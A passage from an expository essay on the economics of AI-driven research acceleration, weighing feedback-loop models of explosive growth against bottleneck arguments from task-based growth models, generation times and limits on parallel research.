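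With the hardware and training set-up fixed, the essay's author guesses that such optimisations could save a factor of 20 compared with a careless early version, and perhaps a factor of 3 many months later. The author also suggests that the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 breaks down roughly into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. The optimisation figure is close to Gundlach's remainder of a little over 2 for low-level code and fuller use of the chips, but the essay draws on other work by Gundlach, and its author disclaims expertise in training language models. If these guesses are roughly right, optimisations, the component with the clearest ceiling, account for a small part of past progress.

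Ceilings on the other components are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms have already become orders of magnitude more efficient and may continue to improve by large factors. They suspect that filtering the text used in initial training gives a one-time boost. Data for later training may be easier to keep improving, because AI could help design the tasks that models practise on.

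### Why passing the condition once is not enough

The feedback condition may hold today but not later, because it describes only the effect of the next small improvement, at the current values of p, θ and β. In the added-cost example, the left side starts at 2.06, far above the threshold, but the acceleration still ends after A has risen about fourfold.

Forethought makes the same point about feedback in AI research generally. Whether growth runs away depends on how the rate of progress responds to A at every level A will reach, so measurements over a limited range can't establish whether it will. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence that growth will run away, and one below 1 is some evidence that it won't. Forethought also recommends looking at how the elasticity has been changing. In the added-cost example, this would give an early warning, because the left side has fallen to 1.55 by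 the time A2 reaches 3, while overall growth is still accelerating. With real data, an analyst would need to estimate the elasticity precisely enough to detect the decline.

Even if the condition held forever, A need not reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose Ȧ = A × log A, with A above 1. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1 but approaches 1 as A rises. The growth rate then grows exponentially, but A is finite at every date. The infinity after 7.7 years in the product example comes from assuming that the elasticity stays at 1.2.

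The result that A becomes infinite by a fixed date also comes from assuming that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and start using that system. Forethought calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite.

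Forethought considers such a minimum very likely, because the loops that take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own supporting software, cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. This is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the mathematics. If each trip multiplied A by the same factor, growth would accelerate while the generation time fell, then hold at a fast, constant rate once the generation time reached its minimum. Growth would slow only as A neared a ceiling, whereas in the bottleneck case it begins to slow as soon as it has peaked.

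The link between efficiency and useful capabilities can also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. If broad capabilities respond less and less to efficiency, perhaps because data on practical work are scarce, their superelasticity is negative. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capabilities did not. For capabilities measured on a single scale, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is near zero, because Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. This evidence concerns the link from A to C and doesn't show how pass-through from A2 to A will change.

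A temporary acceleration can still be large. In the added-cost example, overall growth peaks at 3.1 times its starting rate and returns to the starting rate only after A has risen nearly eightfold. If A starts out doubling once a year, this rise takes about 18 months, compared with three years at the initial growth rate. With σ = 3/4, the accelerating phase alone raises A 134-fold. Forethought points out that AI research running at ten times its human pace would produce a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers as an explosion, even if its growth rate did not keep rising.

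It is unclear how soon a real acceleration would fade. In a METR note on their paper, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list reasons it might, including AI skills limited to particular algorithms and shortages of data and compute. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

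## The case that the slowest part sets the pace

Economists have studied uneven progress since the 1960s, when William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. In his best-known example, a string quartet needs as long to play a piece by Beethoven today as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times as much in an hour. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, the slow sectors take up a growing share of spending and workers, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards theirs. Charles Jones (2025), the economist behind the Jones equation, argues that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

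When people buy the products of a fast and a slow sector in fixed proportions, the hours of labour each sector needs add up in the same way as compute in the added-cost form. If each sector starts with half the workforce and only one sector improves by 4% a year, overall growth slows from 2% to 0.36% a year over almost 60 years.

Computers seem to fit the pattern. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. But the share had risen from 3.7% in the late 1990s, and firms can raise it by giving computers new tasks. The series therefore reflects both cheaper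 computing and wider use, so it is only indirect evidence about σ.

### The task model

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this logic to AI in 2017. In their model, output requires a fixed range of tasks, and people or machines can do each one. The tasks combine through a CES function with σ below 1, so all of them are essential. Machines do a share m of the tasks, which rises over time, and people do the rest.

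Automation helps even when machines and people get no better at any task, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Spreading L workers evenly over the remaining share, 1 − m, gives

effective labour = L × (1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction, x, of the *remaining* human tasks each year. Effective labour then grows at the rate x/(1 − σ). People save enough for capital to keep pace, so output grows at the same rate. With x = 1% and σ = 0.5, output grows by 2% a year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, but growth never speeds up because the few tasks left to people still limit output. If automation stopped altogether, this source of growth would end.

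Explosive growth is possible in the model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Output then depends only on capital, and machines can build more machines without human labor. With fixed technology, this gives exponential growth. If technology also improves, growth can accelerate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe robots that double in number one year and triple the next. They find that automating research alone may not be enough for explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the 2017 paper's position as being that a growth singularity is possible in principle, but hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded in practice.

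Something other than labour could also be the last bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines replace labour but land and natural resources stay fixed, with a constant 5% share of income. Growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. They set σ between land and everything else at exactly 1. With σ below 1, land's share would rise towards 100% and growth would stall. They doubt this hard limit is near, since the resource share is below 5% and not noticeably rising.

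### If AI perfected some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the perfected tasks make up a share s of total cost, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

If the elasticity of substitution between inputs, σ, is 0.5, making one input unlimited can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s), where s is that input's initial share of output. This is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at that elasticity unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer.

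Charles Jones gives a more drastic example in a summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The formula gives 19% when s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

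The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that replaced workers contribute nothing elsewhere. If every freed input could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at σ = 0.2 would be 138% instead of 19%. Neither extreme is realistic for an economy, since an accountant cannot start rewiring buildings the next day. In AI training, however, chips that no longer have to run one operation can usually run another. The 19% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for compute, though it may suit specialised researchers better. Economy-wide estimates of σ also don't measure how architecture, data and low-level code combine.

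### Measuring past automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do. For car making, these included assembling engines and attaching tires. They then asked it whether machines did each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and about 4.2% in the computer industry.

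With σ = 0.3, the growth formula implies that automation at 1.7% a year should raise effective labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti put the actual growth at 2.3%, which leaves roughly nothing for other sources, including people getting better at the tasks they still do. The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

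They then imagine that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This is probably the best historical argument for the bottleneck view, because rapid improvement in a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little, and most growth came from extending that improvement to new tasks.

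But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". The 87% also assumes that σ is 0.3, so it isn't independent evidence that tasks are complements. They base that value on studies of substitution between capital and labour, whose estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ, because in practice firms can also change which tasks they automate.

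### From past automation to forecasts

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A constant share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas follow the Jones equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, so the return to research, r, is only 1/3.

In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, which set σ at 0.5, this loop makes output per person 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Their March draft lowered σ to 0.3 and put the gain at 13% by 2060, with growth reaching 2.5% a year by 2075. Slides from Jones's May talk show a gain of about 15% by 2060. The near-term result has therefore been fairly stable, even though the estimates behind it have changed a good deal.

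The drafts compare three long-run possibilities. Machines may eventually do every task, people may keep about 3% of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. The first path ends in explosive growth. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. Yet the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so data from the next few decades would hardly help distinguish them.

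In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on the total strength of the feedback, Φ:

Φ = r × [a + b × s/(1 − s)].

Here a 1% increase in ideas raises people's productivity at their tasks by a% and machines' by b%, and s is capital's share of income. Growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the rate of population growth if Φ is below 1, and explodes if Φ is above 1.

The March draft has a = 0.5, b = 4.13 and s of about 0.36, which makes Φ roughly 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run economic growth would be 19% a year. That rate is surprising for a model meant to continue historical patterns, but the economy approaches it very slowly because Φ is so close to 1. In the January draft, long-run growth was explosive. A modest revision to the inputs can therefore change the long-run outcome completely while hardly changing the forecast for 2060.

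Jones and Tonetti also run a fast scenario, in which machines across the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, making Φ about 2. In the March draft, growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the May slides, the 2040 figure is 13%. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

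The choice between these scenarios matters far more than any of the revisions. The gain of 4% by 2040 assumes that automation continues on its post-1950 path, and the data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much office work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a later draft with σ = 0.2, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its author expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, after which human labour would no longer be the weak link and its low σ would stop mattering. This forecast depends on progress on cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. The rival forecasts differ mainly on how soon automation will spread.

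### The argument from steady growth

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) supports this case with broader economic history. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research, but none permanently raised the growth rate. People now have access to about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

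Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth and will probably change the world much more over 30 years than the internet did. But he argues that most of the gain comes only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In his talk, he cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. He also cites radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Reading scans was only part of their job. Jones adds that harm may come sooner than the gains, because damage to a single weak link can be enough to cause it.

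The steady 2% growth rate is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it first appears, because ordinary balanced growth would also produce it, with a rising research effort offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Jones himself suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. The record also covers only technologies that left many tasks to people, so it cannot show what would happen if AI left very few. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth did accelerate when the Industrial Revolution began.

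In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to the tasks within research. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. For example, if AI became perfect at tasks that make up half the cost of research, and σ = 0.5, research input would double by the static formula. This would raise the level of algorithmic efficiency once but not its long-run growth rate, unless AI then took over more tasks or some other feedback set in.

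### Minds and economies made of many parts

An older argument from online debates about AI is that if a mind's intelligence depends on many different modules that each do a similar amount of the computation, upgrading one barely improves the whole. By Amdahl's law, if each of twenty modules takes 5% of the mind's thinking time, making one infinitely fast speeds up thought by about 5%, and making nineteen infinitely fast speeds it up only 20-fold.

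Jones similarly describes a chain in which 17 of 20 links become infinitely strong. If the links have equal cost shares, the static formula gives a 6.7-fold gain at σ = 0.5 but only a 61% gain at σ = 0.2. The number of unimproved parts is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bottleneck unless one also knows how well other parts can make up for them.

The usual reply is that economies have grown by orders of magnitude even though their parts are as varied as those of any mind. When a material or component becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives firms a strong incentive to use less of it, produce it in a new way or replace it. An AI developer has the same incentive to work around whichever module is slowing the system down.

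This reply refutes the idea that a system with many parts can never improve enormously. It is weaker on whether improving only some parts is enough. If Jones and Tonetti are roughly right about the period since 1950, the economy grew because firms kept automating new tasks, and it would have grown far less if machines had only got better at tasks they already did. It also took 150 years for US income per person to rise about 20-fold, at 2% a year. Workarounds may come much faster in software than in factories, but we can't tell from the economic record how much faster.

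### Coey's criticisms of the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's January draft contains little that is specific to AI. Coey accepts it as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to break with the past. Changing the numbers in the model would address some of these criticisms, but others would require a different model.

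AI may change the research process itself by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. This is the easiest possibility to accommodate, as a lower β or a higher λ in the Jones equation. With the March draft's numbers, lowering β from 3 to just below 2.85 would push Φ above 1 and turn eventual steady growth into explosive growth. That need not change the next few decades much, since the January draft had an explosive baseline and still gave a gain of only 19% by 2060. A large change in β would matter sooner.

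Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose stock grows through investment in AI. This would fit easily, because the model already lets capital replace people completely at any task. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they became good at the tasks people still do, or became cheap enough to take over those tasks sooner. Representing people and AI working together on a task would take more work, because the model has either people or machines perform each task. A better machine therefore never directly makes a person more productive at a task people still do. If people and AI could work on a task together, progress on the slowest tasks would no longer have to fall to the 0.5% a year at which people improve by themselves.

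A more serious criticism is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which raises machines' productivity at every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody in the model can direct research at a bottleneck. In reality, the scarcer a task becomes, the more a company can earn by improving it. Jones and Tonetti could give each group of tasks its own stock of ideas and let firms choose where to invest. Their March draft, released 18 days after Coey's essay, still uses a single stock.

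Adding directed research might change the forecasts less than Coey hopes. Companies have always had reasons to work on their most expensive problems, so the automation rates since 1950 already reflect those efforts. The forecasts would change if AI made research easier to redirect than before, or if the remaining tasks responded unusually well to research. If those tasks lag because research on them rarely succeeds, spending more on that research would help only a little.

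The hardest criticism to address is that AI does not improve itself in the model. Ideas raise output, and a fixed share of output funds research into all kinds of ideas. A breakthrough that makes AI research ten times as productive cannot directly speed up the next breakthrough, though it can in models of algorithmic efficiency. To include that feedback, Jones and Tonetti would need a separate equation for AI progress, with its own return to research and its own supply of compute. AI could then improve very quickly while the economy grew slowly.

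Weak links would remain even if self-improving AI perfected all cognitive work. If it did nothing to speed up the automation of physical work, the gain under the static formula would still be at most 19% at σ = 0.2, or 138% if all the freed inputs could move to other tasks. For growth to continue beyond that, AI would also have to help automate the remaining tasks.

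## The case that improving several parts sustains acceleration

If AI speeds up research on several technologies at once, and each of them makes AI more useful, progress in one can offset the growing difficulty of progress in another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how strong these links have to be for growth to become explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

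### Two technologies that speed each other up

The simplest version has two technologies, software (S) and hardware (H), which multiply in output. Human research effort stays constant. Each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, but better hardware speeds up software research and better software speeds up hardware research. Leaving out constants:

growth rate of S = H^φ1 × S^(−β1)

growth rate of H = S^φ2 × H^(−β2)

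The exponents φ1 and φ2 are spillovers. For example, φ1 is the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware improves by 1%.

Software's growth rate rises as long as the boost from hardware outweighs software's own diminishing returns, so that φ1 × growth of H > β1 × growth of S. For hardware's growth rate to rise, φ2 × growth of S must exceed β2 × growth of H. Multiplying the two inequalities together and cancelling the growth rates gives

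φ1 × φ2 > β1 × β2.

If this holds, both growth rates can rise together, and the system moves towards a path where they do. If the product of the spillovers is smaller than the product of the β terms, both growth rates eventually fall.

With spillovers of 0.6 and β terms of 0.5, the spillovers' product (0.36) exceeds that of the β terms (0.25), so growth explodes. If S and H start equal, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone. With hardware fixed, each doubling of software would take 1.41 times as long as the last.

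The explosion may still be slow. If the first doubling takes a year, S and H become infinite in these equations after about 15 years with spillovers of 0.6, and after about 145 years with spillovers of 0.51. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, likewise warns that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

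Because the spillovers multiply, a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. For example, spillovers of 0.3 and 1.2 have the same product as two of 0.6. But if hardware did nothing for software research, no spillover from software to hardware, however large, would make growth explode.

### The rule for many technologies

With more than two technologies, there are too many possible loops to check one by one, so the general method is to put all the links in a table called a feedback matrix. The matrix below uses spillovers of 0.3 and 1.2 and keeps both β terms at 0.5. Each entry is the percentage rise in a technology's rate of progress (Ṡ or Ḣ).

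| | After a 1% gain in software | After a 1% gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software progress | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Rate of hardware progress | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Suppose software improves by 1% and hardware by 2%. The rate of software progress rises by 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1%, and the rate of hardware progress by 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2%. Each increase is 1.1 times the initial gain in that part. Most other mixes of gains produce increases in different proportions from the initial gains. The factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it measures the combined strength of all the loops.

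Growth explodes if this eigenvalue is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At exactly 1, steady exponential growth is possible. The eigenvalue in the example is above 1, so the rates of progress rise by a larger percentage than the levels of technology, and both growth rates increase. The same test works with more technologies, but it requires estimating up to 100 matrix entries for ten technologies and up to 10,000 for a hundred.

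### When the links run through AI

The rule becomes much simpler if the technologies help one another only by making AI more capable. Suppose each component i has a weight w in AI capability, and AI does a share f of the research tasks on it. If AI's tasks and people's tasks combine as a weighted product, a 1% rise in capability raises research input on that component by f%.

On a balanced growth path, a component grows r times as fast as research input, where r is its return to research. Capability growth of 1% can therefore sustain growth of r × f% in the component, which adds w × r × f% to capability. Growth accelerates if these contributions add up to more than the original 1%:

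sum over components of (r × f × w) > 1.

The two algorithmic components in the earlier example each had a weight of 1/2 and a β of 1, and a 1% rise in capability sped up research by 1.2%. Each component that AI helps to improve therefore contributes 1.2 × 1/2 = 0.6. If AI helps to improve only one component, the total is 0.6 and growth slows. If it helps to improve both, the total is 1.2, and each doubling of overall efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before.

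AI doesn't have to be equally good at improving A1 and A2. If the elasticity of progress to capabilities stays at 1.2 for A2, growth accelerates as long as the elasticity for A1 is above 0.8. Neither component would sustain acceleration by itself.

This is a strong answer to the worry that AI will improve only some parts of training, if the lagging parts respond at all. Its strength depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the elasticities are 0.9 for A1 and 1.5 for A2. In an equal-weight product, the total is again 1.2 and stays there. If the two processes' compute requirements add instead, pass-through shifts towards A1 as A2 pulls ahead. The total drops below 1 once A2 is more than five times A1, and the acceleration eventually ends.

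### When AI pays for its own inputs

The argument so far assumes that compute is fixed, but an economic feedback loop can increase it. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. A company's revenue can pay for more compute long before AI has a visible effect on GDP.

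Their condition for acceleration adds three channels:

1. The core loop, in which more capable AI improves algorithms directly.
2. Spending on training compute and data, which raises capabilities without any change in algorithms.
3. Spending on experimental and inference compute, which speeds up algorithmic research.

As an illustration, suppose capability is proportional to effective compute and β is 1. Suppose also that a 1% rise in capability directly speeds up algorithmic research by 0.6% and raises output by 0.25%, and that training, experimental and inference compute all grow in proportion to output. The core loop then contributes 0.6 and the extra training compute 0.25. If a 1% increase in both experimental and inference compute speeds up research by 0.8%, the third channel adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The total is 1.05, just enough for growth to accelerate.

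The response of output to capability is the least certain number here. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending, so the amount they can spend depends heavily on expectations. The effect on the wider economy has been harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

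Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides the loops differently, into better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The last loop needs robots that can build both factories and more robots. If doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, r is about 1 before counting any improvement in the robots. World population is a historical example of growth through more inputs and better ideas. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

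Once AI has fully automated each loop, the r values add up. Forethought guesses that software alone has a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, software and chip technology together 75%, and all three loops 90%. These guesses leave out regulation and other human obstacles, but allow for some correlation between the loops, since all three are weak if greater intelligence turns out to help research very little.

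### The calibrated model

Davidson and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 for software, 5 for computer hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. By these figures, doubling cumulative research makes software twice as efficient and hardware 32 times as efficient, but raises productivity elsewhere by only 25%.

With these returns, growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13% of the tasks that people do in every sector. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the threshold is 17% of the tasks in each.

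A short calculation reproduces both numbers. The effective amount of AI labour is the product of software, hardware and the number of chips bought with output, so each has a weight of 1. If AI does a share f of the tasks everywhere, software research contributes f to the total, hardware research 5f, and the production of goods and services f. General research contributes about 0.53f, which is 0.32f divided by labour's share of income, taken as 60%. The division accounts for the additional ordinary machinery that higher productivity pays for. The total of 7.53f passes 1 when f is 13%. With only software and hardware research, the total is 6f and the threshold is 17%.

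Hardware research supplies two-thirds of the total in the first case and five-sixths in the second, so the thresholds are low largely because of chips. Forethought started from the same return of 5 but noted that it covers all inputs to hardware research. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the return to automating it is about 3, which would raise the thresholds to 18% and 25%. Forethought also lowered its estimate because chip designers may be approaching the limits of current technology, but raised it to account for the effect of extra compute on the quality of AI models.

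Automation affects growth only modestly until it nears the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. They also write in the column that automating a hardware research task matters about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods, but the calibrated returns imply that it matters five times as much.

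In the paper's best-known simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. By the arithmetic above, software contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software research alone would only reach the threshold of 1, and the small amount of automation elsewhere raises the total above it. If the return to software research were below about 0.67, output would not become infinite in this scenario, and published estimates of that return vary widely.

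All these results assume that σ is 1, so each automated task keeps the same weight in output however abundant AI becomes. If AI does 13% of the tasks and the supply of AI labour rises a thousandfold, total input rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and it can keep rising without limit. At σ = 0.5, even an infinite supply of AI labour for those tasks would raise total input by only 15% under the static formula, so a threshold of 13% makes sense only when σ is 1.

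The history of automation is a reason to doubt that σ is 1. In a task model with σ = 1, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti roughly count 81% of tasks as done by machines by 2023, yet capital's share in their model is only about 36%. The count may be wrong, and it does not weight tasks by cost, but it would have to be very wrong to be consistent with σ = 1. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and extend their model to σ below 1, where the result depends on how fast automation spreads.

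### Better training and cheaper inference

The same reasoning applies within algorithmic research. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency, which makes models more capable for a given amount of training compute, from inference efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of a model on the same chips. More capable models can improve both, and running more copies also speeds up research on both.

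This adds a loop that passes through inference. Better training makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes inference cheaper, and cheaper inference provides more AI labour for research on training. This loop's strength adds to the core loop's, so the system can accelerate even if the core loop's own strength is below 1.

For example, let β be 1 for both kinds of efficiency, and suppose that a 1% gain in training efficiency speeds up training research by 0.7% and inference research by 0.6%. A 1% gain in inference efficiency speeds up each kind of research by 0.4%. The core loop contributes 0.7. The loop through inference contributes

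(0.4 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.4.

The denominator is below 1 because more efficient inference also speeds up research on inference efficiency. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates, although neither kind of efficiency could sustain acceleration alone. If a 1% gain in inference efficiency sped up training research by 0.2% instead of 0.4%, the second term would fall to 0.2 and the total to 0.9.

That link is probably weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, where an AI agent found its first improvements cheaply but made roughly no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding gains for about $2,500 per 1% speed-up. If agents soon run out of ideas, running more of them adds little.

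The agent's curve comes from a single run on one narrow problem, and a more capable model's curve might level off much later. But if extra inference did stop helping research on training, a company could run its models ever more cheaply without speeding up the growth of their capabilities.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these models leave out the generation time, which is how long each cycle of a feedback loop takes. In a Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that efficiency can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite.

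If the first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two years. If instead the second cycle takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Efficiency then stays finite at every date, so there is no singularity, even if each cycle multiplies efficiency by an enormous and growing factor.

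Generation time matters most for loops that involve hardware. Ord estimates that better initial training takes months, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Forethought similarly expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and chip production the longest. Yet hardware research has by far the highest return in the calibrated model. If a new generation of chips took two years to design and build, only three generations would fit into the six years before the simulated singularity.

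A delay between efficiency gains and their effect on research can prevent infinite efficiency while still allowing very fast growth. In the example where AI improves both algorithmic components, overall efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years if the first doubling takes a year. If the same equation runs in six-month steps, so that each gain helps research only from the next step on, efficiency rises about 1,800-fold in eight years, and doublings still come faster and faster.

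Ord describes a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity, though many analysts would read the pattern as a sign of an approaching singularity. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training by trial and error.

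### Limits on parallel research

Automation could also supply more researchers than a project can use at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) argues that standard models wrongly let extra researchers speed up progress without limit. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, also co-wrote Cunningham's paper.

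Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. The Jones equation accounts for some duplication through λ, but however small λ is, the equation still implies that enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In reality, someone has to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, usually several times over.

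Trammell proposes that effective research input is the smaller of two quantities: the research labour and compute available, and the amount that a field can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine. The second quantity rises with better tools, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that lets teams of AI agents work together.

This changes the test for an explosion. Suppose compute is fixed, so the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and the return to research is 1.2 with β = 1. If the ceiling on useful parallel work rises at least as fast as efficiency, it doesn't affect the acceleration, and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the ceiling is binding and rises by only 0.9% for each 1% gain in efficiency, each doubling takes 0.95 times as long. If it rises by only 0.83%, growth is exponential. Automation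 could still have raised the growth rate a great deal by then, but the rate would stop increasing.

In this model, an explosion therefore requires a return to research above 1, but that is no longer enough. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the ceiling has, so we can't tell from historical data how fast the ceiling could rise.

Some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments at once without making any single one finish sooner. Coordination may be easier to improve. Copies of an AI model can share code, results and full records of their work without years of training, so replacing human teams with them could bring a large one-time increase in useful parallel work. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken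 longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The limit applies to the *number* of researchers, which most of these models use to represent AI's contribution. Davidson and colleagues treat better algorithms mainly as a way to run more AI labour on the same chips. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, because developers could also make each AI researcher more intelligent. Trammell agrees that better judgement in each researcher could speed up progress even where more copies would not.

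Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period, and recording when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point can move. The fixed period matters because in a longer test the remaining improvements would also get harder to find, and it would be difficult to separate that effect from the effect of duplicated work.

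## The case that bottlenecks give way if automation spreads fast enough

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds for explosive growth depend on setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do hold back progress, more so as AI labour becomes abundant. Whether progress can still accelerate depends on whether automation shrinks the set of those tasks fast enough. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) studied a similar race between automation and capital accumulation across the whole economy.

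### Capability and efficiency

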